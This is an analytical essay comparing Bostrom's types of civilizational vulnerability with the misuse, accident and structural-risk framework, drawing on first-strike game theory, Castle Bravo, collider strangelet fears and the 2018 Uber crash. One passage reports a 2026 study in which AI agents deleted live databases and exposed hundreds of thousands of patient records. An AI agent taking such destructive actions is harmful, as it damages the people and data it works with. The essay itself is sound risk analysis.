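Bostrom thinks that making even a few powerful states more peaceable could greatly reduce a Type-2a danger, because there are so few such states. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that regard each other as Finland and Sweden do. Reducing a Type-2b danger this way would require changing the values of billions of people, in competition with the advertisers, religions and social movements already trying to do so.

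### Pressure in both directions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how a technology changes people's incentives, and how existing incentives change the way people build and use it. Several of their questions about how technology changes incentives also describe the conditions for Type-2 vulnerabilities. They ask whether a technology makes it harder to tell attackers from defenders, increases uncertainty, or creates "new trade-offs between private gain and public harm". In the first-strike game, confusion about who is attacking raises q, the chance that each side assigns to an attack. In Bostrom's income example, X measures the trade-off between private gain and public harm.

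Zwetsloot and Dafoe's leading example of AI changing incentives is almost the same as Bostrom's thought experiment, and it is the closest similarity between the two texts. AI could process surveillance data well enough for some states to find and destroy previously secure missiles, submarines and command systems. Even defensively minded governments would then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. Any resulting war might not involve AI. Bostrom says in a footnote that advances in sensors, data processing, AI and drones are already threatening nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

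Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the railway timetables of 1914. The historian A. J. P. Taylor became known for arguing that these timetables left governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. As the National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* summarizes the argument, nobody could stop a mobilization once it had begun, because the whole plan would unravel and the opportunity might not return. In the game, the timetables put whoever moved second at a disadvantage, which lowers the threshold for moving first. The trains worked as intended, and nobody needed to misuse them for this risk to arise.

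Competition also influences the technology. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the pressures on Uber's engineers before the fatal crash of 2018, and to autonomous weapons. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that such weapons carried serious accident risks, but thought the United States might adopt them anyway if its adversaries gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Schelling's work contains an older example, in which two states each decide how readily their warning systems will sound the alarm. A more sensitive system is better at detecting a surprise attack, but also more likely to start a war by mistake. Each state has good reason to choose high sensitivity, but both would be safer if they agreed on lower sensitivity.

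### Whether changing one agent would help

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structure from misuse and accident by asking whether a change in one agent's behavior could greatly reduce the chance of harm. The misuse and accident perspectives assume that it could, while the structural perspective assumes that it often would not.

Type-2b meets this test almost perfectly, since one person who gives up driving changes the climate by a few parts in a billion at most. Bostrom says that one actor's caution does "basically nothing" against a Type-2b vulnerability, but only that it "may not help much" against a Type-2a one. The two-state game shows why he is less definite about Type-2a.

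Suppose one of the two states resolves never to strike first. If it keeps this to itself, its rival is as frightened as before and may still strike, in which case the peaceful state loses 100 instead of 60. If it can prove its resolve, q falls to zero, the rival does better by waiting, and one agent has removed the danger. But if a successful strike brings a gain, the rival will strike anyway. On Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, then, whether a first-strike danger is structural depends on whether one side can reassure the other and whether there is anything to gain from war.

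Schelling suggests that a state could also visibly reduce its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or pay for a better warning system for its enemy. He compares this with two partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. One agent can lower the risk in this way, but only by changing the situation that both face.

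The First World War is a harder case for the test because historians disagree about what a single government could have changed. The National Interest's *The Great War* contrasts the view that the war was an accident, brought on by things such as arms races and inflexible timetables, with the view that Germany was responsible. It reports that historians have come to give more weight to German responsibility. If Germany's leaders chose the war, a different decision by them might have prevented it, and the case looks much less structural.

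Others dispute this. A scholarly forum, H-Diplo/ISSF (2017), reports an argument that historians who blame Germany have underrated how far it was reacting to Russian moves. The forum calls "war by timetable" a vexed question. The National Archives mentions the possibility that the alliances caused the war and the railways were only a catalyst. *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, published by 1914-1918-online, reports that no consensus has lasted long in more than a century of debate. The railways still illustrate what a structural cause would look like, but they can't establish that structural causes start wars. Anyone who applies the test to a real event has to judge what would otherwise have happened, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about that.

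### Deliberate strikes, lost privacy and numbers of actors

A state that launches a nuclear first strike kills people on purpose, so the triad could call it misuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines misuse as people intentionally deploying AI systems to cause harm, and a first strike would fit that definition if "weapons" replaced "AI systems". It also fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broader wording, which covers any unethical use, at least for readers who think that a pre-emptive nuclear attack is always wrong.

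Later definitions leave the case just as unclear. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Dafoe, defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, or one system, would not have prevented. A diagram in the report also describes them as harms for which no single agent is at fault. The two descriptions conflict in the case of a first strike. If the rival was about to attack anyway, restraint by the side that struck would not have prevented the war, but most people would still blame that side for striking.

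Bostrom's Type-2a doesn't depend on blame, so it includes governments that act from fear as well as those that act from greed. It would also include a set of rulers who each killed much of their own population to stay in power, if the combined deaths reached his threshold. In a footnote, he raises this case and suggests that AI police and robot workers could remove the risk of revolt and economic collapse that would deter such rulers today. Under the triad, the killings would count as misuse, with structural causes in the background.

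Structural risk is wider than Type-2 because it includes smaller harms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention lost jobs, lost privacy and monopolies, which AI could encourage if it gives big companies an advantage. None of these comes close to Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which even the First World War did not reach.

The two approaches can differ widely on loss of privacy. People may give up their privacy one convenient app at a time, which follows the same pattern of incentives as Type-2b but without the devastation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat this as a structural harm. Bostrom recognizes the dangers of surveillance, but his most drastic remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities requires a great deal of it.

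The triad puts two nuclear powers and eight billion polluters in the same class, although they need different remedies. A government can let a few polluters escape and fine the rest afterwards, because dangerous emissions take years to build up, but it can't treat a first strike that way. Bostrom also doubts that stronger domestic control would help with Type-2a. The bloodiest wars between states have relied on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. He thinks Type-2a requires an authority that can bind states, while Type-2b may require both a treaty and governments able to enforce it on their own citizens.

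Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish between problems within a country, where legislatures and courts can change incentives, and problems between countries, where nobody has that authority. This distinction is separate from how many actors are involved. Climate change involves billions of people and crosses borders, while a price war between two companies may stay within one country.

### A lens or a category

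In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone argue that it is a mistake to treat structural risk as a class that an event can belong to, as all of these comparisons do. They see structure primarily as a perspective one can take on any risk, by asking which incentives make harmful actions more likely even for competent and well-intentioned people. Since any risk can be looked at this way, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the existential risk from AI is structural. A better question is how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it.

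They allow that somebody could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries would be vague. Their examples fall into two overlapping groups. In one, incentives contribute to a risk from AI, as when competitive pressure leads people to hand increasing control to AI systems. In the other, AI contributes to the risk of an event that may not itself involve AI, such as a nuclear war.

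Many people use "structural" as a category anyway. David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, says that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". He recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer, although the post rejects this kind of estimate. His claim still makes sense as a rough statement that incentives matter more than most people in the field think.

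The choice also affects what people work on. Shah and colleagues say that their areas of risk are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and that many real cases will be mixtures. Their report still leaves out structural risks, because these often need new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create alone. This division of labour is sensible if structural risks are separate problems, but if structure is a lens, the same incentives also contribute to the misuse and misalignment that the report covers.

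*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools available to AI systems that act on their own, describes structural risks from such systems as mostly theoretical so far. It also lists real mistakes in which AI agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Someone using the structural lens would ask whether commercial pressure led companies to deploy those agents too early. If it did, structural causes have already done harm that the study classes as mistakes.

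Clarke later doubted that even the lens was worth the extra abstraction. In the comments under the post, he wrote that the main point to remember was that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture. Sorting risks by which of the three is mostly responsible would require a definition of "mostly".

Bostrom's Type-2 avoids part of this difficulty because it requires that the incentives make devastation the default outcome in the present world order, not merely contribute to it. But he also analyzes the other types in something like structural terms. In his conclusion he traces civilization's exposure to "two structural properties" of the world order, weak preventive policing and weak global governance. Weak preventive policing makes Type-1 so dangerous, even though every attack in "easy nukes" is a deliberate crime.

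## Hidden dangers, compared with accidents

In a Type-0 vulnerability (hidden danger), sensible, well-meaning people adopt a technology that devastates civilization because they misunderstood what it would do. This can happen without an extremist or a frightened government. Bostrom arrives at this type through two calculations that American physicists made about nuclear weapons, one right and the other badly wrong.

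### Trinity and Castle Bravo

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, realized that a nuclear explosion would create a temperature never before reached on Earth. This could conceivably set off a self-sustaining thermonuclear reaction in the surrounding air or water. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered calculations, which indicated that the air would not ignite. The Trinity test of 1945, the first nuclear explosion, confirmed this.

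Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes from a 1946 report in which three Manhattan Project scientists examined whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The main fear was that nitrogen nuclei would fuse and heat the air enough for more of them to fuse. The scientists calculated that the hot air would always lose more energy as radiation than these reactions released, even when they chose values that made ignition more likely for figures they were unsure of. Heating enough air to the necessary temperature would also have taken far bigger bombs than anyone was then considering. Even so, the scientists ended their report, written the year after the first bombs exploded, by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, as Bostrom points out.

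The wrong calculation was for Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected only lithium-6 to contribute and predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. But lithium-7 contributed even more, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), that was a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The blast destroyed much of the test equipment, and fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) classes this as a failure of the model. The designers understood the relevant theory and knew how much was at stake, but their model of the reactions was too narrow.

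Bostrom thinks people were lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation. If nuclear explosions could ignite the air, and the physicists had overlooked this as they later overlooked the effect of lithium-7, all life on Earth would have ended in 1945. He calls this imaginary history "Castle Bravissimo".

From cases like these he derives Type-0, in which a technology, once discovered, causes inadvertent devastation by default. In a footnote he describes it as the limiting case of Type-1 (easy destruction), requiring no ill-intentioned actors, only ordinary, responsible people who go ahead after an ordinary amount of scrutiny. The r in the Type-1 formula, the share of people willing to destroy, is replaced by the share willing to use the technology at all. That may be nearly everyone, so shrinking the apocalyptic residual would achieve nothing.

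Type-0 is also the only one of the four types whose definition doesn't mention the semi-anarchic default condition. A police force can't watch for a danger that nobody suspects, and a world government that trusted the same calculation would have approved the same test. A world government would, however, have more time to get a second opinion, because it would have no rival to worry about.

### The coordination test

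Bostrom finds "Castle Bravissimo" an imperfect example of Type-0. Suppose the calculations had given a 1 per cent chance that a bomb would ignite the air and oceans, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years of study. The Manhattan Project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they would have feared that Germany had an advanced bomb project and that Hitler wouldn't stop for a 1 per cent risk. They might have decided to run the risk themselves rather than let the Nazis have the only bomb.

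Nobody in this version wants the catastrophe, but Bostrom classifies it as Type-2a (powerful actors) because the strategic situation gives the leaders an incentive to proceed. They impose a risk of destruction on everybody else instead of certain destruction. He therefore counts a disaster as Type-0 only if it comes from bad luck and not from a failure to coordinate, meaning that the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had been adequately coordinated, believing that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

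To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose that having a bomb is worth 5 to a state, the end of the world is worth −1,000, and testing a bomb has a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and ending the world. Testing then has an expected value of 5 − 10 = −5, so two states that trusted each other would both wait.

Suppose one state thinks there is a chance q that its rival will test a bomb anyway. Whether a test would ignite the air is a fixed physical fact, so a second test adds nothing to the danger of the first, and a state that waits still faces an average loss of 10q. Testing is the better choice once q is above 50 per cent. If the state would lose another 50 when its rival had the only bomb, the average loss from waiting rises to about 60q, and testing is better once q is above about 8 per cent. The physical risk is 1 per cent throughout, so the state switches from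 waiting to testing only because it fears its rival.

If a calculation instead put the chance at one in a million, the average loss would be 0.001 against a gain of 5. The two states would go ahead whether or not they trusted each other, and if the calculation was wrong, the case would be Type-0. A known risk can also qualify as Type-0 if the benefit is large enough. If the bomb were worth 20, the coordinated states would accept the 1 per cent chance too. Whether a case is Type-0 therefore depends on what the actors value as well as what they know.

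It also depends on a guess about what the project's leaders would have done. The physicist Arthur Compton later said it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. If they had all felt that way, even a race with Hitler wouldn't have persuaded them to take that risk, though this is easier to say after winning the war. Some evidence suggests the race was partly imaginary. Bostrom cites an account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, which suggests that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, and that this may have reduced Hitler's interest in the bomb.

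### Surprising strangelets

Bostrom's cleaner example is "surprising strangelets", an imagined physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter. People worried about this when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the controversy seems to have started when the physicist Frank Wilczek, trying to calm fears about black holes, mentioned strangelets as a speculative possibility. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but his comments set off a surge of media inquiries.

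*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson on what would have to go wrong. Strangelets would have to exist, which is conceivable, and form fairly stable lumps, which is unlikely. They would also have to be negatively charged, although theory strongly favours a positive charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them, which is exceedingly unlikely. A panel that included Wilczek concluded in its *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" a catastrophe. The panel did not try to decide how much risk would be acceptable or to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity.

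The panel also used evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years without turning it into strange matter, which limits how dangerous such collisions can be. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* lists the resulting upper limits on the chance of disaster over ten years of running the collider. In the panel's revised paper, these were about 2 in 100 billion, 2 in a million and 1 in 100,000, depending on how strangelets are assumed to form. With six billion people alive in 2000, the lowest limit corresponds to 0.12 expected deaths and the highest to 60,000. These are upper limits, not estimates, but the highest is not very reassuring. According to *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the panel later acknowledged that unlucky properties of strangelets could invalidate all such limits, and relied on theoretical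 arguments that it found compelling but couldn't quantify.

A safety argument can be mistaken. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis is flawed, and one in a thousand that disaster follows if it is. The possible flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. *Probing the Improbable* describes a partial remedy, which is to use several theories and models so that the conclusion doesn't depend on only one. Physicists did this when they assessed the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

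Bostrom thinks that if the strangelets did appear, a hidden flaw in the analysis would be a far more likely explanation than extreme bad luck. A flaw also fits his definition better, because Type-0 requires devastation to be the default outcome, and it wouldn't be the default if its correctly calculated chance were one in a billion.

Even this example involves some coordination problems. In another footnote, Bostrom notes that the people who fund physics may care more about satisfying curiosity, and less about safety, than the public whose money they spend. Nations also compete for prestige through large experiments. A better-coordinated world might therefore build fewer colliders.

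### A car that did not brake

The triad defines an accident by how a system behaves, regardless of what anyone knew beforehand. A virus escaping from a laboratory or a false alarm in a nuclear warning system can count as an accident even though people have worried about such events for decades. So can harm from a misaligned AI system whose developers had ample warning. None of these dangers is hidden in Bostrom's sense. The triad also includes small accidents and ones that happen once in thousands of uses, whereas Type-0 requires devastation by default.

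Type-0 is broader than the accident category in one respect, because it doesn't require any system to misbehave. Chlorofluorocarbons worked as intended in refrigerators while they damaged the ozone layer. A more harmful chemical could create a Type-0 vulnerability in the same way if nobody noticed its effects until it was too late. If scientists discovered the damage in time but everybody kept using the chemical because it was cheap, the vulnerability would be Type-2b (many small harms).

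Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of a misleading accident is the Uber crash of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona. A modified Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

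Part of the crash fits the triad's definition of an accident exactly. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her movement history, so it couldn't predict her path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The software then worked as designed. To avoid violent reactions to false alarms, its engineers had made it hold back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision completely. It couldn't, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Braking at the system's permitted maximum throughout the last 1.2 seconds would have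 reduced that to roughly 18, ignoring the time the brakes need to engage.

Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

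Zwetsloot and Dafoe, writing before the NTSB finished its investigation, say that the car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to save her, but that engineers had switched the braking off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. But the NTSB found that Uber's software detected something early and did not identify it as a person about to cross in front of the car. The engineers' motives are also less clear than Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest. Business Insider saw an email in which the engineers justified suppressing emergency manoeuvres by saying that sudden braking or swerving could endanger inattentive drivers nearby. They sent it two days after a product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a demonstration planned for the end of the year, and employees said that managers wanted to impress a new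 chief executive who might cancel the project. The engineers may have been concerned about both safety and how the car would look.

Whatever the motive, the engineers knew they were giving up a protection. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed outside crosswalks, and their training covered this. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed an "anticipated safety risk". Uber relied on the operator to intervene, and a few months earlier it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. That night, the operator was looking down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

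A disaster with the same causes and a billion victims wouldn't be Type-0, because the danger was known. If competition had pushed the developers into the trade-off, the disaster would be Type-2a.

### Blame and the word "accident"

Krueger mainly objects to treating accident and misuse as the only options, which he thinks hides cases like these. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless governments regulate them. Calling a resulting catastrophe an accident, he argues, excuses people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that villains intended it. He thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it in exchange for a large personal benefit.

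Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind report on AI safety, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounds more like an excuse than "accident" does, because it suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point about rhetoric, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, even though incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

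Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, pointed out that road safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident", and thought the word suggests that nobody should be blamed. Steven Byrnes replied that President Carter set up a commission on "the accident at Three Mile Island", the 1979 nuclear reactor failure, and that the commission assigned plenty of blame. Shah and Byrnes are right by the triad's definition, because carelessness can make a system behave in unintended ways. But Krueger is right that the definition covers cases with very different levels of blame.

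Criminal law separates them. Krueger's post includes a slide on legal notions of culpability, adapted from one by Henry Ashton, and a comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists similar levels in plain words. The last two columns of the table are inferred from the definitions. Neither Bostrom nor Zwetsloot and Dafoe have matched their definitions to the law.

| Legal step | What the person knew | Bostrom's types | The triad |
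|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The harm was the aim | Type-1, and Type-2a in a deliberate first strike | Misuse |
| Known side effect | The harm would follow from pursuing something else | Type-2a, if a state wages a war that it knows will ruin neutral countries | Misuse if the act is unethical, often with structural causes |
| Recklessness | There was a chance of harm | Type-2a, as in the 1 per cent version of "Castle Bravissimo" | Accident, often with structural causes |
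| Negligence | They should have known of the chance | Type-0, if the usual checks were too lax | Accident |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected them to know | Type-0 | Accident |

The legal steps apply to people, so one event can involve several steps. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation, according to BusinessLive's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The engineers had weighed a known danger against false alarms, which looks closer to recklessness than to an unforeseeable accident, although they could say they had relied on the operator.

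Type-0 is harder to place because Bostrom asks only for an "ordinary amount of scrutiny". If ordinary scrutiny is too lax for a technology that could end civilization, a whole society can be negligent while every scientist meets the usual standard. The Castle Bravo designers may have been in that position when they left lithium-7 out of their model.

Deliberately accepting a tiny risk, as in running a collider, is also hard to classify. It would be reckless under the table's short description, because the physicists know there is some chance of harm. Courts, however, usually reserve recklessness for unjustifiable risks. Bostrom's coordination test similarly depends on whether people with no rival to fear would have thought the risk worth taking.

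## Two sorting principles: who gains the power, and what causes the harm

Bostrom's types differ from one another in several ways at once. An extremist with a home-made bomb differs from a frightened government in motive, in how many others could do the same, and in how much a single act destroys. A physicist who runs a collider differs from both in not knowing about the danger. Separating these variables shows that Bostrom's types leave out one combination, and that the triad sorts by almost entirely different variables.

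### The variables in each scheme

Bostrom's types differ in how many actors can cause the harm, how common the motive to act is, how much damage one act does, and whether anyone knows about the danger. In Type-1 (easy destruction), many actors can do large damage with one act, but the motive is rare. In Type-2a (powerful actors), only a few actors can do this, but the motive is common. In Type-2b (many small harms), a great many actors can act and the motive is common, but each act does slight damage. The danger is known in these three types but unknown in Type-0 (hidden danger), where the other variables can take almost any value.

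If each variable has only two values, there are sixteen combinations, and eight of them can't make devastation the default outcome. Four combine few actors with slight damage per act, which never adds up to a catastrophe. The other four involve a rare motive, which is unlikely to turn up among a few actors and produces too little harm when each act is slight. Of the eight that remain, the four with an unknown danger belong to Type-0. Three of the others are Type-1, Type-2a and Type-2b. The last, which combines many able actors, large damage per act, a common motive and a known danger, has no name in Bostrom's typology.

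The triad sorts harms by whether they arise from intent, system failure or incentives, and more than one of these can contribute to the same event. In the Uber crash, for example, the system failed and the company was under pressure.

Bostrom sorts mainly by how many actors, and which ones, a technology enables to cause great harm, while the triad sorts by what causes the harm. Motive is the only variable the two schemes share, but Bostrom considers how common it is rather than whether it was bad, which is the triad's criterion. For example, a government that strikes first out of fear has a very common motive for doing something terrible.

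### Four types against three sources

Neither Bostrom nor Zwetsloot and Dafoe crossed the two classifications, so the placements in this grid are inferences from their definitions.

| | Misuse | Accident | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 (easy destruction) | Crowded: an extremist releases a home-made plague | Empty: the definition requires people willing to destroy | Scientists racing to publish spread a deadly recipe |
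| Type-2a (powerful actors) | Several dictators kill much of their own populations to stay in power | A developer launches an unsafe AI system to keep its lead | Crowded: two frightened states each prepare to strike first |
| Type-2b (many small harms) | Members of a growing mob kill everybody who refuses to join | Thousands of firms cut corners on software, and the failures add up | Crowded: billions of people burn cheap fuel |
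| Type-0 (hidden danger) | Empty: the definition requires responsible users | Crowded: a collider turns the Earth into strange matter | Nearly empty: nations compete for prestige and build colliders too hastily |

If the two schemes sorted dangers the same way, each row would have one full cell and two empty ones. Type-1 and Type-0 come fairly close to that. But the Type-2a row has a plausible example in every column, so we learn little from the Type-2a label about whether malice, error or pressure would set a danger off. We do learn whom to restrain, which is a handful of states or companies. We don't learn that from the misuse label, because the culprit could be one of nine nuclear governments or one of eight billion people, and a treaty would be useful only against the governments.

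Both cells are empty because of how Bostrom worded his definitions. Suppose a thief used a stolen device in a robbery, and it ignited the atmosphere in a way nobody had thought possible. That would be misuse with a hidden danger, but Bostrom describes Type-0 as involving only normally responsible people. This gap hardly matters, since the device would have been just as deadly if an honest person had used it. The empty cell for accidents under Type-1 matters much more, because the unnamed combination belongs there.

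### Many careless users

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that describes two imagined worlds of weapons also gives a numerical example of this case. Of ten billion people, 500 have access to a button that would destroy everything. None of them wants to press it, but each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of doing so by accident. The chance that all 500 avoid it for ten years is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, so destruction within the decade is more than 99 per cent likely.

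Malice hardly matters here because, at Bostrom's rate of one person in a million, the chance that even one of the 500 belongs to the apocalyptic residual is about one in 2,000. About 230 careless people are enough for a 90 per cent chance of disaster per decade. Malicious people alone would produce the same chance only if about 2.3 million people had the button, assuming that every willing person pressed it within the decade. Between those two numbers, devastation is the default outcome because of carelessness rather than the apocalyptic residual.

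The 1 per cent is invented, and anyone with such a button would presumably guard against pressing it by accident. But the range between the two numbers disappears only if people make such mistakes as rarely as they turn to mass murder. Émile Torres, who wrote the article, makes a similar point at greater length in *Agential Risks* (2016). Torres thinks that far more people could cause an existential disaster by accident than would cause one on purpose, and suggests that error would probably be the main danger in a world full of peaceful people with terrible technologies.

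Programmes to make people more moral would do little to prevent slips, because kind people make them too. The Bulletin article reports studies that link general intelligence with fewer accidents, and suggests that enhancing people's cognition might help. But to cut the chance of a slip among 500 people to 10 per cent per decade, each person's chance would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.02 per cent, nearly a fiftyfold reduction.

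None of Bostrom's other types quite fits either:

- Type-2a comes closest. It includes actors who impose a risk on everyone instead of certain harm, so it would cover 500 powerful laboratories that profited from dangerous work. But the people with the button gain nothing from pressing it, and they needn't be powerful.
- Type-2b requires each act to be slightly damaging. A 1 per cent chance of killing ten billion people is an average of 100 million deaths, which isn't slight.
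- Type-0 requires a hidden danger, or at least one that well-coordinated people would wrongly accept. Everybody knows what the button does.

Bostrom came near the case in two footnotes. One treats Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1, which would include careless users if the definition of Type-0 didn't also require the risk to be hidden. The other discusses the "unilateralist's curse", in which well-meaning people with the same goals judge a risky action differently. If enough of them can act alone, somebody will probably take the action even if it is unwise. For example, if twenty laboratories each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a result was safe to publish, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one published it. Bostrom uses the curse to explain how a dangerous secret might get out, but doesn't make it a type of vulnerability.

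Type-1 could also cover careless users if "the apocalyptic residual" were replaced with "people who would cause a catastrophe for any reason". The arithmetic would still work, with the share of willing people becoming the share of willing or careless people. Restricting access would still help, since fewer people could cause a catastrophe, whether deliberately or through carelessness.

Other remedies would no longer fit if Type-1 included accidents. Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual as people whom no punishment can deter, but careless people mostly want to live, so they will accept training, a second key or a safer design. Police watching for plotters would see nothing suspicious in their behaviour. Stretching Type-1 would therefore obscure the cheapest ways of preventing these disasters, and a separate type for easy destruction by mistake would be clearer.

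The triad fits the case better, though not neatly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe connect accidents with an engineer's "patience, competence or caution", so a careless colleague's slip counts as an accident, even though the button works as designed. A reader of Krueger's post suggested that negligent harms fall between accident and misuse. The problem as a whole is also structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because retraining one of the 500 would leave the chance of disaster above 99 per cent.

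### Would one agent, or a different world order, have prevented it?

In their test, Zwetsloot and Dafoe imagine changing the behaviour of only one person or organization. Bostrom imagines changing the whole world order by closing two "governance gaps": weak preventive policing on the small scale, and weak global governance on the large scale.

Bostrom's discussion of remedies covers both kinds of change, so the answers can be put side by side. The Type-0 entries under policing and governance are inferences from its definition.

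| | One actor becomes more cautious | Far stronger policing within states | Far stronger global governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Basically no effect | Closes the main gap | Needed if any state refuses to police |
| Type-2a | May not help much | Doubtful, and could make wars worse | Closes the main gap |
| Type-2b | Basically no effect | Needed mainly when the harmful acts are hard to observe | Needed to stop states free-riding |
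| Type-0 | Can help, unless less cautious actors follow | Little effect | Little effect, apart from more time to check |

Type-1 vulnerabilities expose the small-scale gap most directly, but they can expose the large-scale one too. Bostrom imagines a pathogen so deadly that a single release would kill billions. A state that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would then endanger everybody, however well governed it was otherwise. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates. Some authority would have to be able to overrule it. He says a single dominant superpower that imposed its will in an emergency would be enough to prevent devastation, though he doesn't claim that this would be legitimate or good.

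Bostrom calls the solution to Type-2a "trivial" once global governance is effective. The authority would order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors, or keep an arsenal of its own in case a state cheated. But he defines strong global governance as the ability to solve such problems reliably, so this conclusion follows from his definition. His answer is useful because it identifies which capacity each type requires, though it would help to know how much of that capacity would be enough.

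Type-0 is the only type where one careful actor might make a large difference, because a single experiment could cause the catastrophe. That care helps only until someone less careful gets the same technology. Stronger governments wouldn't reliably help. Bostrom notes in a footnote that leaders with powerful surveillance might become either more or less prone to foolish decisions that increase Type-0 risks.

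One question concerns a very small change and the other a very large one, while most practical policies fall in between. In the example of the 500 careless people, retraining one person would make almost no difference, while perfectly policing the button would remove the danger. Halving everyone's error rate would reduce the chance of disaster per decade from 99 to 92 per cent. Taking the button away from all but 50 people would reduce it to about 40 per cent, without a world government or constant surveillance. Someone who asked only Zwetsloot and Dafoe's question, or only Bostrom's, could easily miss such intermediate policies.

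### How far structure underlies the types

Bostrom traces the danger to weak policing and weak global governance, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat the same two levels of government as central to structural risk. The two accounts match almost exactly at the international level, where both describe a world with no authority able to impose a solution on states. They differ more within countries, where Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry about regulators who lack the money and competence to give companies better incentives, while Bostrom worries about people who would ignore any incentive.

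"Structural" therefore has two meanings in this comparison. In Type-2a and Type-2b, the world order puts pressure on ordinary actors to cause harm, which is what Zwetsloot and Dafoe mainly mean by structure. In Type-1, it provides an opportunity: weak policing lets the few people who want to destroy a city go ahead, but it doesn't give them that desire. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's question about whether dangerous capabilities spread easily covers opportunity as well as pressure, so structure, their third class, also underlies Type-1, though less fully.

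Type-0 is the likely exception, because its definition excludes failures of coordination. An argument that it has structural causes would have to start from the "ordinary" scrutiny it assumes, because institutions decide what is ordinary. Bostrom describes the ethos of science as getting every ball out of the urn as fast as possible and showing it to everyone. Where that ethos keeps scrutiny low, it is a structural cause. But more scrutiny would only make an unnoticed danger less likely, and nobody can say by how much.

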